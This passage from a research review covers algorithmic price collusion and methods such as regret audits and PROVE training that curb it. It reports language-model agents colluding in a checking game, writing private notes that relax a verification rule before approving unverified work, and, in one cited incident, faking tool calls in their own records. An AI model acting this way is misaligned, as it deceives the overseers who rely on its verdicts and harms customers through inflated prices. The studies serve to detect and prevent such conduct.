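An example shows the reason for using the stricter measure, calibrated regret. Two sellers have costs of 0.1 and 0.2, and each buyer values each product at a random amount between 0 and 1. Competitive prices would be about 0.50 and 0.55. Seller 1 can recognise buyers who value both products at no more than 0.5. It charges them 0.30 and everybody else 0.66, while seller 2 always charges 0.66. No single price for all buyers would have earned seller 1 more, so it has no ordinary regret. But it would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66, so it does have calibrated regret.

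Under the proposal, a seller passes if its calibrated regret tends to zero. It can pass whatever its competitors do, which matters because a regulator applies the rule to one firm at a time. The proposal also allows sellers to use what they know about demand. If all hotels in a business district charge more on weekdays because more people travel then, their prices move together without collusion.

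The regulator has to work out what the seller would have earned at other prices. In the original audit, the seller must charge every possible price with some probability and record those probabilities. The regulator can give more weight to sales at rarer prices, so a sale at a price with a probability of 2% counts fifty times. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, drop the requirement to try every price. Where data are missing, their audit assumes the values that would make the seller's regret highest, and the seller passes only if its regret is still low. They consider the method best suited to online markets with very frequent sales, because it needs a lot of data. Shop A, with one price a day, would probably not produce enough.

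The audit also depends on the seller's costs. In the standard game a unit costs 1. If it cost 1.53, the Nash price would be 1.925, and two sellers who charged that would have no regret. A regulator who considered a cost of 1.53 plausible would therefore have to pass a perfect cartel charging 1.925. Hartline and colleagues found the same problem with simulated Q-learners, whose regret looked high when the auditor knew their costs to within a narrow range and low when it allowed a wide one. Still, a marketplace can check shop A's invoices for kettles more easily than it can calculate the price of kettles under competition.

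A seller whose algorithm simply optimises badly would also fail. Hartline and colleagues accept this because algorithms with low calibrated regret are readily available and a firm has little reason to use a worse one. That argument is weaker for shop B, which may use a language model for reasons unrelated to how well it optimises prices.

### One seller without regret

If limiting one seller could lower everyone's prices, the marketplace would not need to limit every agent. Collina, Arunachaleswaran and Jagadeesan (2025), in *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems*, study this in a simpler market. $N$ sellers offer the same product at prices between 0 and 1, supplying it costs them nothing, and the cheapest seller gets all the customers. The competitive price is close to 0 and the monopoly price is 1. The sellers start in an equilibrium of the repeated game, possibly one sustained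 by threats. One seller then switches to a no-regret strategy, meaning one whose average regret tends to zero whatever the others do. Collina and colleagues have in mind a person who takes over from an AI agent, but the mathematics also applies to an agent under a regret limit.

If that seller was in the less profitable half of the market, the average price falls to roughly

$$\frac{\ln N + 1}{N},$$

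up to a constant factor. This is 0.33 for ten sellers and 0.06 for a hundred. With two sellers, however, the price can stay as high as 0.85.

To see how, suppose that once its rival starts cutting prices, the other seller draws its price at random, so that the chance of a price above $p$ is $c/p$ for any $p$ between $c$ and 1. The no-regret seller then earns $p \times c/p = c$ whatever price it picks in that range. With $c = 1/2$, this is exactly what it earned when both charged 1 and split the customers, so it had no reason to start cutting. A slight adjustment to the random prices makes a price just below 1 the best choice for the no-regret seller. The customers pay the lower of the two prices, which averages

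$$c + \int_c^1 \frac{c}{p}\,dp = c\,\big(1 + \ln\tfrac{1}{c}\big) = 0.5\,(1 + 0.69) \approx 0.85.$$

The maximum price falls quickly as more no-regret sellers take part. With $M$ of them, the price can't exceed about $M/e^{M-1}$, whatever the other sellers do. This limit is 0.74 for two, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five. A developer that supplied regret-limited agents to several shops could therefore lower prices across a whole market.

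The result for a single seller is more fragile. The price can stay close to 1 if the most profitable seller is the one that switches. It can also stay there, with any number of sellers, if the others work out new strategies after the switch. The second case seems closer to a market of agents that keep learning.

*Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (2025) reports an experiment in which participants could hand their pricing to an algorithm that had already learnt to collude. Fewer did so over time, and final prices were significantly lower than in markets without the algorithm. This fits the theory that collusion is hard to maintain in a mixed market, although the experiment did not limit the participants' regret.

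### High prices without threats

*Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) shows what can go wrong when only one of two sellers has no regret. In the same kind of market, one seller (the learner) adopts a no-regret algorithm, and the other (the optimiser) then looks for a profitable policy against it. The optimiser can draw its price from the same distribution every day, whatever the learner does, so it can't be making threats.

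The optimiser can keep prices high even with a carelessly chosen strategy. Suppose it picks any price between 0 and 1 with equal probability. If the learner charges $p$, it makes the sale with probability $1 - p$ and earns $p(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p = 1/2$. So the learner learns to charge 0.50 and earns 0.25 on average. The optimiser makes the sale whenever its own price is below 0.50, which earns it 0.125 on average. Customers pay an average of 0.375, although the competitive price is close to zero.

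The optimiser can do better with the random prices from the previous example. The learner again charges almost 1, and the optimiser's average profit is $c\,\ln(1/c)$, which is highest at $c = 1/e \approx 0.37$. Both sellers then earn about 0.37, and customers pay about 0.74. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues found this value numerically for markets with up to 200 possible prices. They also prove that prices stay well above the competitive level in a market where the higher-priced seller keeps some customers, as long as customers are sensitive enough to price.

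If the learner has no swap regret and the optimiser chooses its distribution well, their strategies form an approximate equilibrium, so neither seller has much reason to change strategy. A limit on reactions would not affect the optimiser, which never reacts, and the learner would pass a regret audit.

The optimiser would not pass the audit. The learner charges almost 1, so the optimiser could have earned almost 1 by always charging slightly less, and its regret is about 0.63. Hartline and colleagues make this point in reply, and say that two sellers can't both have vanishing calibrated regret while prices stay high. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues agree, and conclude that it is important for both sellers to meet the condition. They also show that prices become competitive if both sellers use certain common no-regret algorithms.

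But the optimiser could never have earned that 0.63. If it had undercut the learner every day, the learner would have lowered its prices too, and both would have earned almost nothing. Regret takes the rival's prices as given, so a seller under a regret limit has to behave as if its rival won't react. A regret limit is a workable way to require this of an algorithm, but American courts have hesitated to demand it of people. In a 1988 case that Hartline and colleagues quote, Judge Breyer asked how anyone could order a firm to ignore its competitors' likely reactions when it sets a price.

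Whether the optimiser colludes at all is debatable. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes recent work that reserves the word "collusion" for high prices that several firms sustain jointly, and treats some high algorithmic prices as one firm's failure to compete. Customers pay the same either way. The marketplace would therefore have to constrain both shops, because limiting only shop A could leave shop B free to keep prices high.

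Even with both shops under the limit, prices could take a long time to fall. *Delegate Pricing to Algorithms* (Askenazi-Golan, Plumb and colleagues, 2026) models two firms that choose how fast their algorithms learn in a market where prices are certain to become competitive eventually. In some markets, a firm that cuts its price quickly makes its rival do the same, so both may prefer to learn slowly and keep prices high for longer. In one example, a firm did best with a learning rate of about 0.91 when its rival's was 1, although it could have chosen any rate. Average regret still tends to zero in such a market. A useful limit would have to apply over short periods, but the audit needs long records.

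Outside markets, a regret limit can encourage collusion. In Cahyono's checking game, agents usually earned points for accepting a partner's work without the required evidence, so an agent that followed the rule and rejected the work would have more regret than one that broke it. Limiting regret makes an agent pursue its own reward more consistently. This helps customers when collusion means giving up a quick profit, but it doesn't help a user whose two coding agents are both rewarded for approving bad code.

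### Training several agents under limits

Researchers have also extended constrained learning itself to groups. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, introduced two methods, MACPO, which is based on constrained policy optimisation, and MAPPO-Lagrangian, which uses multipliers. All the agents share one reward, and each agent $i$ has its own cost $C^i(s, a^i)$ and its own limit $d^i$. The agents together have to solve

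$$\max_{\pi}\; J(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C^i(\pi) \le d^i \ \text{ for every agent } i.$$

An agent's immediate cost depends on the state and its own action. Other agents affect that cost only later, by changing the state, as when a car runs a red light and creates a hazard for others a moment afterwards.

MACPO updates the agents one at a time, and each takes into account the policies that earlier agents have just adopted. When the joint policy changes from $\pi$ to $\pi'$, the cost of agent $i$ satisfies

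$$J_C^i(\pi') \;\le\; J_C^i(\pi) + L^i(\pi'^{\,i}) + \nu^i \sum_{h} D_{\mathrm{KL}}^{\max}(\pi^h, \pi'^{\,h}).$$

Here $L^i$ estimates the effect of agent $i$'s own new policy, and $\nu^i$ is a constant. The sum adds up the largest change that each agent makes to its behaviour in any state. Other agents' changes can therefore push agent $i$ over its limit, unless every agent changes only a little. Gu and colleagues prove that, in an idealised version of the algorithm, the shared reward never falls and every agent stays within its limits after every update.

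The neural network version relies on samples and approximations, so it does not guarantee that every run stays within the limits, as *SafeDiSTL* (2026) points out. According to *A Review of Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022), MAPPO-Lagrangian takes less computing time on most difficult tasks but offers no hard guarantee. In Gu and colleagues' tests with simulated robots, both methods consistently met the limits and earned rewards comparable to those of other methods.

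None of this stops the agents from colluding. If shops A and B trained their agents together with their total profit as the shared reward, the agents would learn to act as one firm and charge the monopoly price. They could still meet every limit on late deliveries or customer complaints. The guarantee covers the costs the developer wrote down, so it would reduce collusion only if one of those costs measured it. A cost on shop A's price alone would again amount to a price cap. Regret doesn't fit the format as it stands, because it also depends on the price shop B charges at the same moment.

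If the shops train separately, the guarantee no longer applies. Each agent then has its own reward, and nothing keeps shop B's changes small, so those changes can make the last term in the bound large.

### What a direct test would need

No published experiment appears to have used constrained policy optimisation, MACPO or MAPPO-Lagrangian to prevent collusion. CURB comes closest, but it adds a fixed penalty to Q-learning and sets no limit.

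A fair test would need agents that collude when unconstrained, and some learning agents don't. Constrained policy optimisation improves a policy by following a gradient. *Persistent Partners Raise Prices Among Learning Agents* (2026) reports that agents trained in a similar way, by policy gradient alone, never learnt to collude. In a simplified version of the market without a language model, they reached a collusive outcome at none of 265 test points, while Q-learning agents did reach such outcomes. A researcher who constrained agents like these and then saw competitive prices might credit the constraint with a result that came from the learning rule.

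Frick's soft actor-critic agents did learn to collude, so constraining them would be a better place to start. The researcher could also give the agents a collusive policy first and see whether the constraint removes it. In *Persistent Partners*, agents trained by policy gradient kept such a policy at all 80 test points when their choices were nearly deterministic, but lost it when their choices were more random. The researcher would therefore have to keep that randomness the same when comparing agents with and without the constraint. The test should also include an unconstrained rival that can learn to take advantage of the constrained agent, since that is how prices stayed high in Arunachaleswaran and colleagues' market.

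## Can agents be trained not to collude?

Training without a constraint has almost eliminated collusion in one setting. In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) retrained a language model to play Shi and colleagues' checking game, in which two agents review each other's work. Each agent may approve the other's work only after receiving its complete log, but the log never fits into their messages. Before training, both agents approved without the log in 65.0% of episodes. Afterwards they did so in 1.0%, although they kept their full memory and could still earn points by breaking the rule.

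### Why the game rewards unchecked approval

An agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether or not the log arrived. If no log has arrived and the partner is right with probability $p$, approving earns $10p$ points on average and rejecting earns $10(1-p)$, so approving earns more whenever the partner is right more than half the time. The untrained model solved 87% of its tasks. At that rate, approving earns 8.7 points on average and rejecting earns 1.3.

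An agent that follows the rule therefore keeps receiving feedback that its verdict was wrong. Luo and colleagues examined the records published by Shi and colleagues to see how agents respond. Of 100 agents running on the model Qwen3.6, 98 wrote themselves a private note relaxing the rule before they first approved without a log. When an agent that had been rejecting wrote such a note, it approved in the next episode 63.8% of the time, compared with 11.4% after other notes.

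Training on the game's own points would reinforce this behaviour. A developer might try to prevent that with an extra penalty for approving bad work. Let a correct verdict earn $+1$ and a wrong one $-1$, and let approving bad work cost a further $\lambda$. Without a log, the expected rewards are

$$\text{approve: } p - (1-p)(1+\lambda), \qquad \text{reject: } (1-p) - p,$$

so rejecting pays more only if

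$$\lambda > \frac{4p-2}{1-p}.$$

For rejecting to earn more than approving on average, the penalty for approving a partner's mistake has to exceed about 11 if the partner is right 87% of the time, 36 at 95% and 196 at 99%. A penalty that is large enough at first becomes too small as the agents improve, which they may do during the same training. A large penalty also makes the reward noisy. With a penalty of 12 at $p = 0.87$, approving earns only 0.08 less than rejecting on average, but each approval earns either $+1$ or $-13$.

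The required penalty grows because it applies only when the partner's work is bad, which is rare with a good partner. Before any penalty, approving without a log earns $4p - 2$ more than rejecting, which is at most 2. A penalty of just over 2 on every approval without a log would therefore be enough for any $p$, but whoever runs the training would have to know whether the log arrived.

### A reward for evidence

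In this game, software can check that. It cuts the partner's log into pieces of 50 characters and counts the log as received if at least 99% of the pieces appear word for word in the partner's messages. Luo and colleagues base the training reward for each verdict on the result:

| | Approve | Reject |
|---|---|---|
| Log received, work correct | +1 | −1 |
| Log received, work faulty | −1 | +1 |
| No log received | −1 | 0 |

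Without the log, rejecting earns 1 more than accepting, however often the partner is right. Rejecting unseen work earns 0, and a correct verdict made with the log earns more, so the agents have a reason to send and request logs when they can. An agent that rejected everything would miss many of the rewards for correct verdicts.

The agents never see these numbers. Their context shows the game's usual points and feedback, so they face the same temptation to collude in training as in the tests. The new reward only determines how their weights change.

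### How group relative policy optimisation works

Luo and colleagues change the weights with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing the difference by the group's standard deviation. *DAPO* (2025) explains that this comparison replaces the second network that PPO trains to predict the expected reward. Training makes the words of an attempt more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Clipping discourages large changes in a single update.

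In PROVE, a group is four runs through the same sequence of tasks. Suppose an agent in episode 4 approves without the log in three of the runs and rejects in the other. The rewards are $-1$, $-1$, $-1$ and $0$, with a mean of $-0.75$ and a standard deviation of about 0.43. Each approval gets an advantage of about $-0.58$, and the rejection gets about $+1.73$.

If the agent approves in all four runs, every advantage is zero and it learns nothing from that verdict. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) describes this as a general weakness of GRPO. This weakness would make established collusion hard to train away. After the sixth episode, pairs of untrained agents colluded 97.5% of the time, so at least nine in ten groups of four would probably have contained only approvals. Luo and colleagues trained on six-episode runs, which cover the period when collusion begins and agents still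 sometimes reject.

A run contains hundreds of calls to the model, and few of them are verdicts. The simplest approach would be to add up the run's rewards and credit every call with the total. Suppose an agent approves without the log once in a run of three episodes, but twice in most other runs. The first run is better than average, so training would reinforce every call in it, including the forbidden approval.

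PROVE instead compares each call with the same call in the other runs. A verdict gets its own reward, a message gets the average reward of both agents' verdicts, and a private note gets the reward of the agent's next verdict. Calls in which an agent works on its own task get $+1$ if its answer is correct and $-1$ if not.

### From 65% to 1%

Luo and colleagues trained a LoRA adapter, a small set of additional weights, for Qwen3.6-27B and left the model's original 27 billion weights unchanged. The adapter adds a change of rank at most 32 to each weight matrix it covers. A ROME edit adds the same kind of change with rank one, but its values come from a formula, whereas training finds the adapter's values by trial and error.

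The researchers updated the adapter 12 times, using 16 runs each time, for a total of 192 six-episode runs. In some of these the log was too long to send, and in others the agents could send it. They then tested the model for ten episodes on each of ten task sequences that they had kept out of training:

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which both agents approved without the log | 65.0% | 1.0% |
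| Runs with at least one such episode | 100% | 10% |
| Individual verdicts that approved without the log | 72.5% | 5.5% |
| Tasks solved | 87.0% | 86.5% |

The first three rows cover only runs in which the log was too long to send. The 1.0% is one episode out of 100. The drop in tasks solved could easily be chance, since its 95% interval extends from a loss of 5.2 points to a gain of 4.0 points.

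On the same sequences, collusion rates for the ten models that Shi and colleagues had tested ranged from 14% of episodes (Gemma 4 31B) to 85% (Gemini 3.7 Flash). Claude Opus 4.6, which solved the most tasks, colluded in 82%. The comparison is not fair, because none of those models had trained on the game, but it suggests that switching to a more capable model would not prevent collusion.

After four updates without crediting agents for their own tasks, the model solved 80.8% of its tasks, compared with 86.7% with the credit and 85.8% before training. It also colluded in 25.0% of episodes, compared with 8.3% with the credit. Luo and colleagues did not test removing any other part of the method. They also did not train a model with a penalty for approving bad work, or with one total reward per run, so their case against those alternatives is theoretical.

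A short test can also understate how much a model colludes. After four updates, the partly trained model colluded in 8.3% of episodes when the test lasted six episodes, but in 47.0% when it lasted ten. At that stage, the training had mostly postponed the collusion. The fully trained model colluded only 2.5% of the time in episodes seven to ten, but no test ran longer than ten episodes.

The tests under changed conditions lasted only six episodes. With the rule reworded, the collusion rate was 51.7% without the training and 0% with it. With messages half as long, it was 40.0% without the training and 0% with it, and with messages twice as long, 51.7% and 1.7%.

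A trained agent also resisted collusion for ten episodes with an untrained partner. It approved work without the log in 8.5% of its verdicts, compared with 69.0% for the partner. The newcomers that Cahyono paired with experienced colluders accepted unverified work in at least 40% of their verdicts while the reward continued. The models and the details of the game differ, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, Luo and colleagues' agent resisted a reward that it could see and earn, whereas clearing an agent's memory had not produced that resistance. Its partner kept approving unverified work as often as before, so each agent whose verdicts matter would need the training.

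### A different lesson from the same feedback

The trained agents still faced pressure to collude. When they rejected work without a log, in 86% of cases they received feedback that they had been wrong, compared with 91% for the untrained agents. They received more than three times as much of this feedback in total, because they kept rejecting such work.

After criticism of a rejection, the untrained agent wrote a note relaxing the rule 78% of the time, and the trained agent did so 32% of the time. After writing such a note, the untrained agent approved without the log in the next episode 72% of the time, and the trained agent 9%. Overall, criticised rejections led to a forbidden approval 58% of the time with the untrained agent and 4% with the trained one.

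Most of this drop came from a change in the verdicts agents gave after writing their notes. If the training had only made relaxing notes rarer, the share would have fallen to about 29%. If it had only changed the verdicts that followed those notes, the share would have fallen to about 7%.

In one test sequence, an untrained agent concluded from the feedback that it should accept its partner's answer if that answer matched its own findings. At the same point, the trained agent planned to ask for the log in exact pieces it could put back together. When the complete log did not arrive, the trained agent rejected the work again.

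The training therefore changed how the agent learns from its context. In the notation $f(h;\,z)$ from the first section, the context $h$ still fills up with feedback that favours breaking the rule, but with the new weights $z$ the agent learns something different from it. Editing the agent's behaviour in the first episode would have corrected nothing, because even the untrained agents never approved without the log in that episode.

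An agent that discounts feedback about its verdicts might also ignore a justified correction, for example if it had misread the rule. Luo and colleagues did not test this. They also identified relaxing notes by keywords, so they may have missed some that used other words.

### Approvals that remain

The training worked much less well in the version of the game where agents could send the log. Trained agents that received the full log approved the work in 92.3% of cases, about as often as before training, so they had not learnt to reject everything. But for 41.5% of verdicts the full log had not arrived, and the trained agents still approved the work in about four-fifths of those cases, compared with 95% for untrained agents.

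The software's check accounts for some of these approvals because it requires an exact copy of the log. In more than a third of them, the reviewer had received the complete log with some extra formatting characters, and in about another quarter it had received at least 90% of the log. A reviewer has no original to compare with, so it may not notice missing text. Yet even when Luo and colleagues compared only letters and digits, 21.0% of all verdicts were approvals without the full log, down from 35.0%. The agents seem to have learnt to reject when the log cannot arrive, but they still often approve without the full log when it could have been sent.

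These results come from one game, one base model and one reported run of the full training. The margins of error reflect only differences between the ten test sequences, so a second training run could turn out differently. The researchers also didn't fine-tune the model afterwards to see whether the old behaviour would return, as it sometimes does after an edit.

The method needs a rule that software can check, such as "approve code only after the tests pass" rather than "approve only careful work." The agents must also be unable to tamper with the evidence. In the July 2026 incident at OpenAI, agents faked tool calls in their own records. Luo and colleagues therefore suggest having tools sign their outputs, or giving agents logs they can add to but not alter.

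### How this differs from a constraint

PROVE replaces the reward, whereas constrained learning would keep it and limit a separate cost. A constrained version could use the game's points as the reward, count each approval without a log as a cost of 1, and limit the average cost. Such an approval gains an agent $10(2p-1)$ points, so the multiplier on the cost would have to reach about 7.4 at $p = 0.87$ and 9 at $p = 0.95$ to cancel this gain, and would never need to be much above 10. The learning algorithm would set the multiplier automatically and adjust it as the agents improved. The constrained version would need the same software check as PROVE.

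With a limit of 5%, however, the constrained agents could break the rule in one verdict out of 20 and would have a reason to do so as often as the limit allowed. PROVE's reward gives agents no such reason because it does not include the game's points. But PROVE does not let a developer choose an acceptable rate of violations. Its training happened to end with 5.5% of verdicts still breaking the rule.

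Raising the penalty from 1 to 100 would probably not have reduced that figure, because GRPO cancels out the change when no log arrives. Girgis and colleagues found that GRPO can cancel out a multiplier in the same way. No published experiment appears to have compared PROVE with a constrained version.

### Training agents that set prices

Garra tried to lower prices by changing the sellers' prompts, payoffs and competitors, but not the language model. Other researchers have trained the models, with less clear results than in the checking game.

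Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025), in *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, fine-tuned GPT-4o on a small set of examples from the prisoner's dilemma, for which they had calculated the best choices. One version learnt to maximise its own payoff. The other learnt to balance its payoff against a moral test, which asks what would happen if everybody acted the same way. Neither saw any prices in training. Pairs of each version then played the standard pricing game, where the Nash price is 1.473 and the monopoly price is 1.925. These are their average prices over the last 20 rounds:

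| Sellers | Prompt about profitability | Prompt about undercutting |
|---|---|---|
| Original GPT-4o | 1.838 | 1.528 |
| Self-interested version | 1.726 | 1.475 |
| Moral version | 1.639 | 1.436 |

Under the first prompt, the moral sellers' price was still more than a third of the way from the Nash price to the monopoly price. Lu and colleagues ran each condition only three times, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

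It is also unclear why the moral version charged less. Two sellers would both earn more if they both raised their prices, so a moral test that considers what would happen if both did the same thing favours the monopoly price unless the sellers also consider their customers, and the prisoner's dilemma has no customers. The moral sellers also rarely changed a price once they had settled on it, which helped a self-interested rival keep its own price high.

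In *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, Tran and Yu (2026) trained a much smaller model, Qwen3-0.6B, with GRPO and rewarded it only for profit. What it learnt depended on the rival it trained against. Against copies of itself, it learnt to charge 0.5 above cost, close to the competitive markup of 0.47, although nothing in the reward discouraged collusion. But the markup it learnt was fixed. When Tran and Yu made all prices and costs ten times as large, the sellers still added 0.5, although the competitive markup was now 4.7.

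Tran and Yu trained one version of the model against a rival that copied its last price, and it learnt to keep its price near the monopoly level. Another version learnt to match price cuts after training against a rival that kept undercutting it. Tran and Yu then paired each version with a copy of itself, and both pairs earned nearly the full monopoly profit.

To find out what kept prices up, the researchers duplicated a running market, forced one seller in the duplicate to cut its price by 10%, and compared the other seller's next price in the two markets. The model that had trained against the copying rival did not react. It priced high because it had learnt to expect retaliation, but it never retaliated itself. In the training run described in most detail, the model that had trained against the undercutter matched the cut in full. A 10% cut lost money in only four of nine training runs.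 An auditor who looked only at profits could not have told the two pairs apart, and an edit to remove retaliation would have had none to remove in the first pair.

None of the models learnt to answer the undercutter with a price war, although that would have been profitable. They hardly ever tried one, and GRPO can only reinforce what a model tries. Likewise, sellers that never try a low price cannot learn from GRPO that it is profitable.

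The same problem affects CURB, which penalises retaliation in Q-learners. *Mitigating Retaliatory Algorithmic Collusion in Repeated Games* reports that the penalty alone only partly reduced collusion, and its guarantee allows two sellers to charge high prices for ever as long as neither threatens the other. The researchers therefore added made-up experiences in which a seller undercuts its rival and nobody retaliates. These had little effect on their own, but together with the penalty they lowered the profit gain from 0.88 to less than 0.01. The researchers calculated the profit in each made-up experience using the market's demand formula, which a real seller would not have.

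Penalizing retaliation may also miss part of what keeps Q-learners' prices high, since their collusion can break down with a new partner. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (2026) notes that when Calvano and colleagues paired agents from separate training runs, the agents needed tens of thousands more periods to coordinate again. If they had learned a general strategy of punishing low prices, it should have worked with a new partner much sooner.

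Training agents for profit can also lead them to collude. In *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents*, a developer repeatedly improved sellers' prompts in one set of markets, and the sellers kept colluding in new ones. Lu and colleagues, like Tran and Yu, offer much weaker evidence that competitive pricing carries over from training to new markets.

To use PROVE's approach on the kettle shops, the marketplace would need a pricing rule that software can check against evidence. It could let shop A's agent raise its price only after an invoice shows that the shop is paying more for kettles, and train the agent to refuse to raise it otherwise. This might have stopped the climb from 22 to 30 euros. But it would not bring the price back down from 30, and it would also block an increase when more people wanted kettles, since no invoice would show that.
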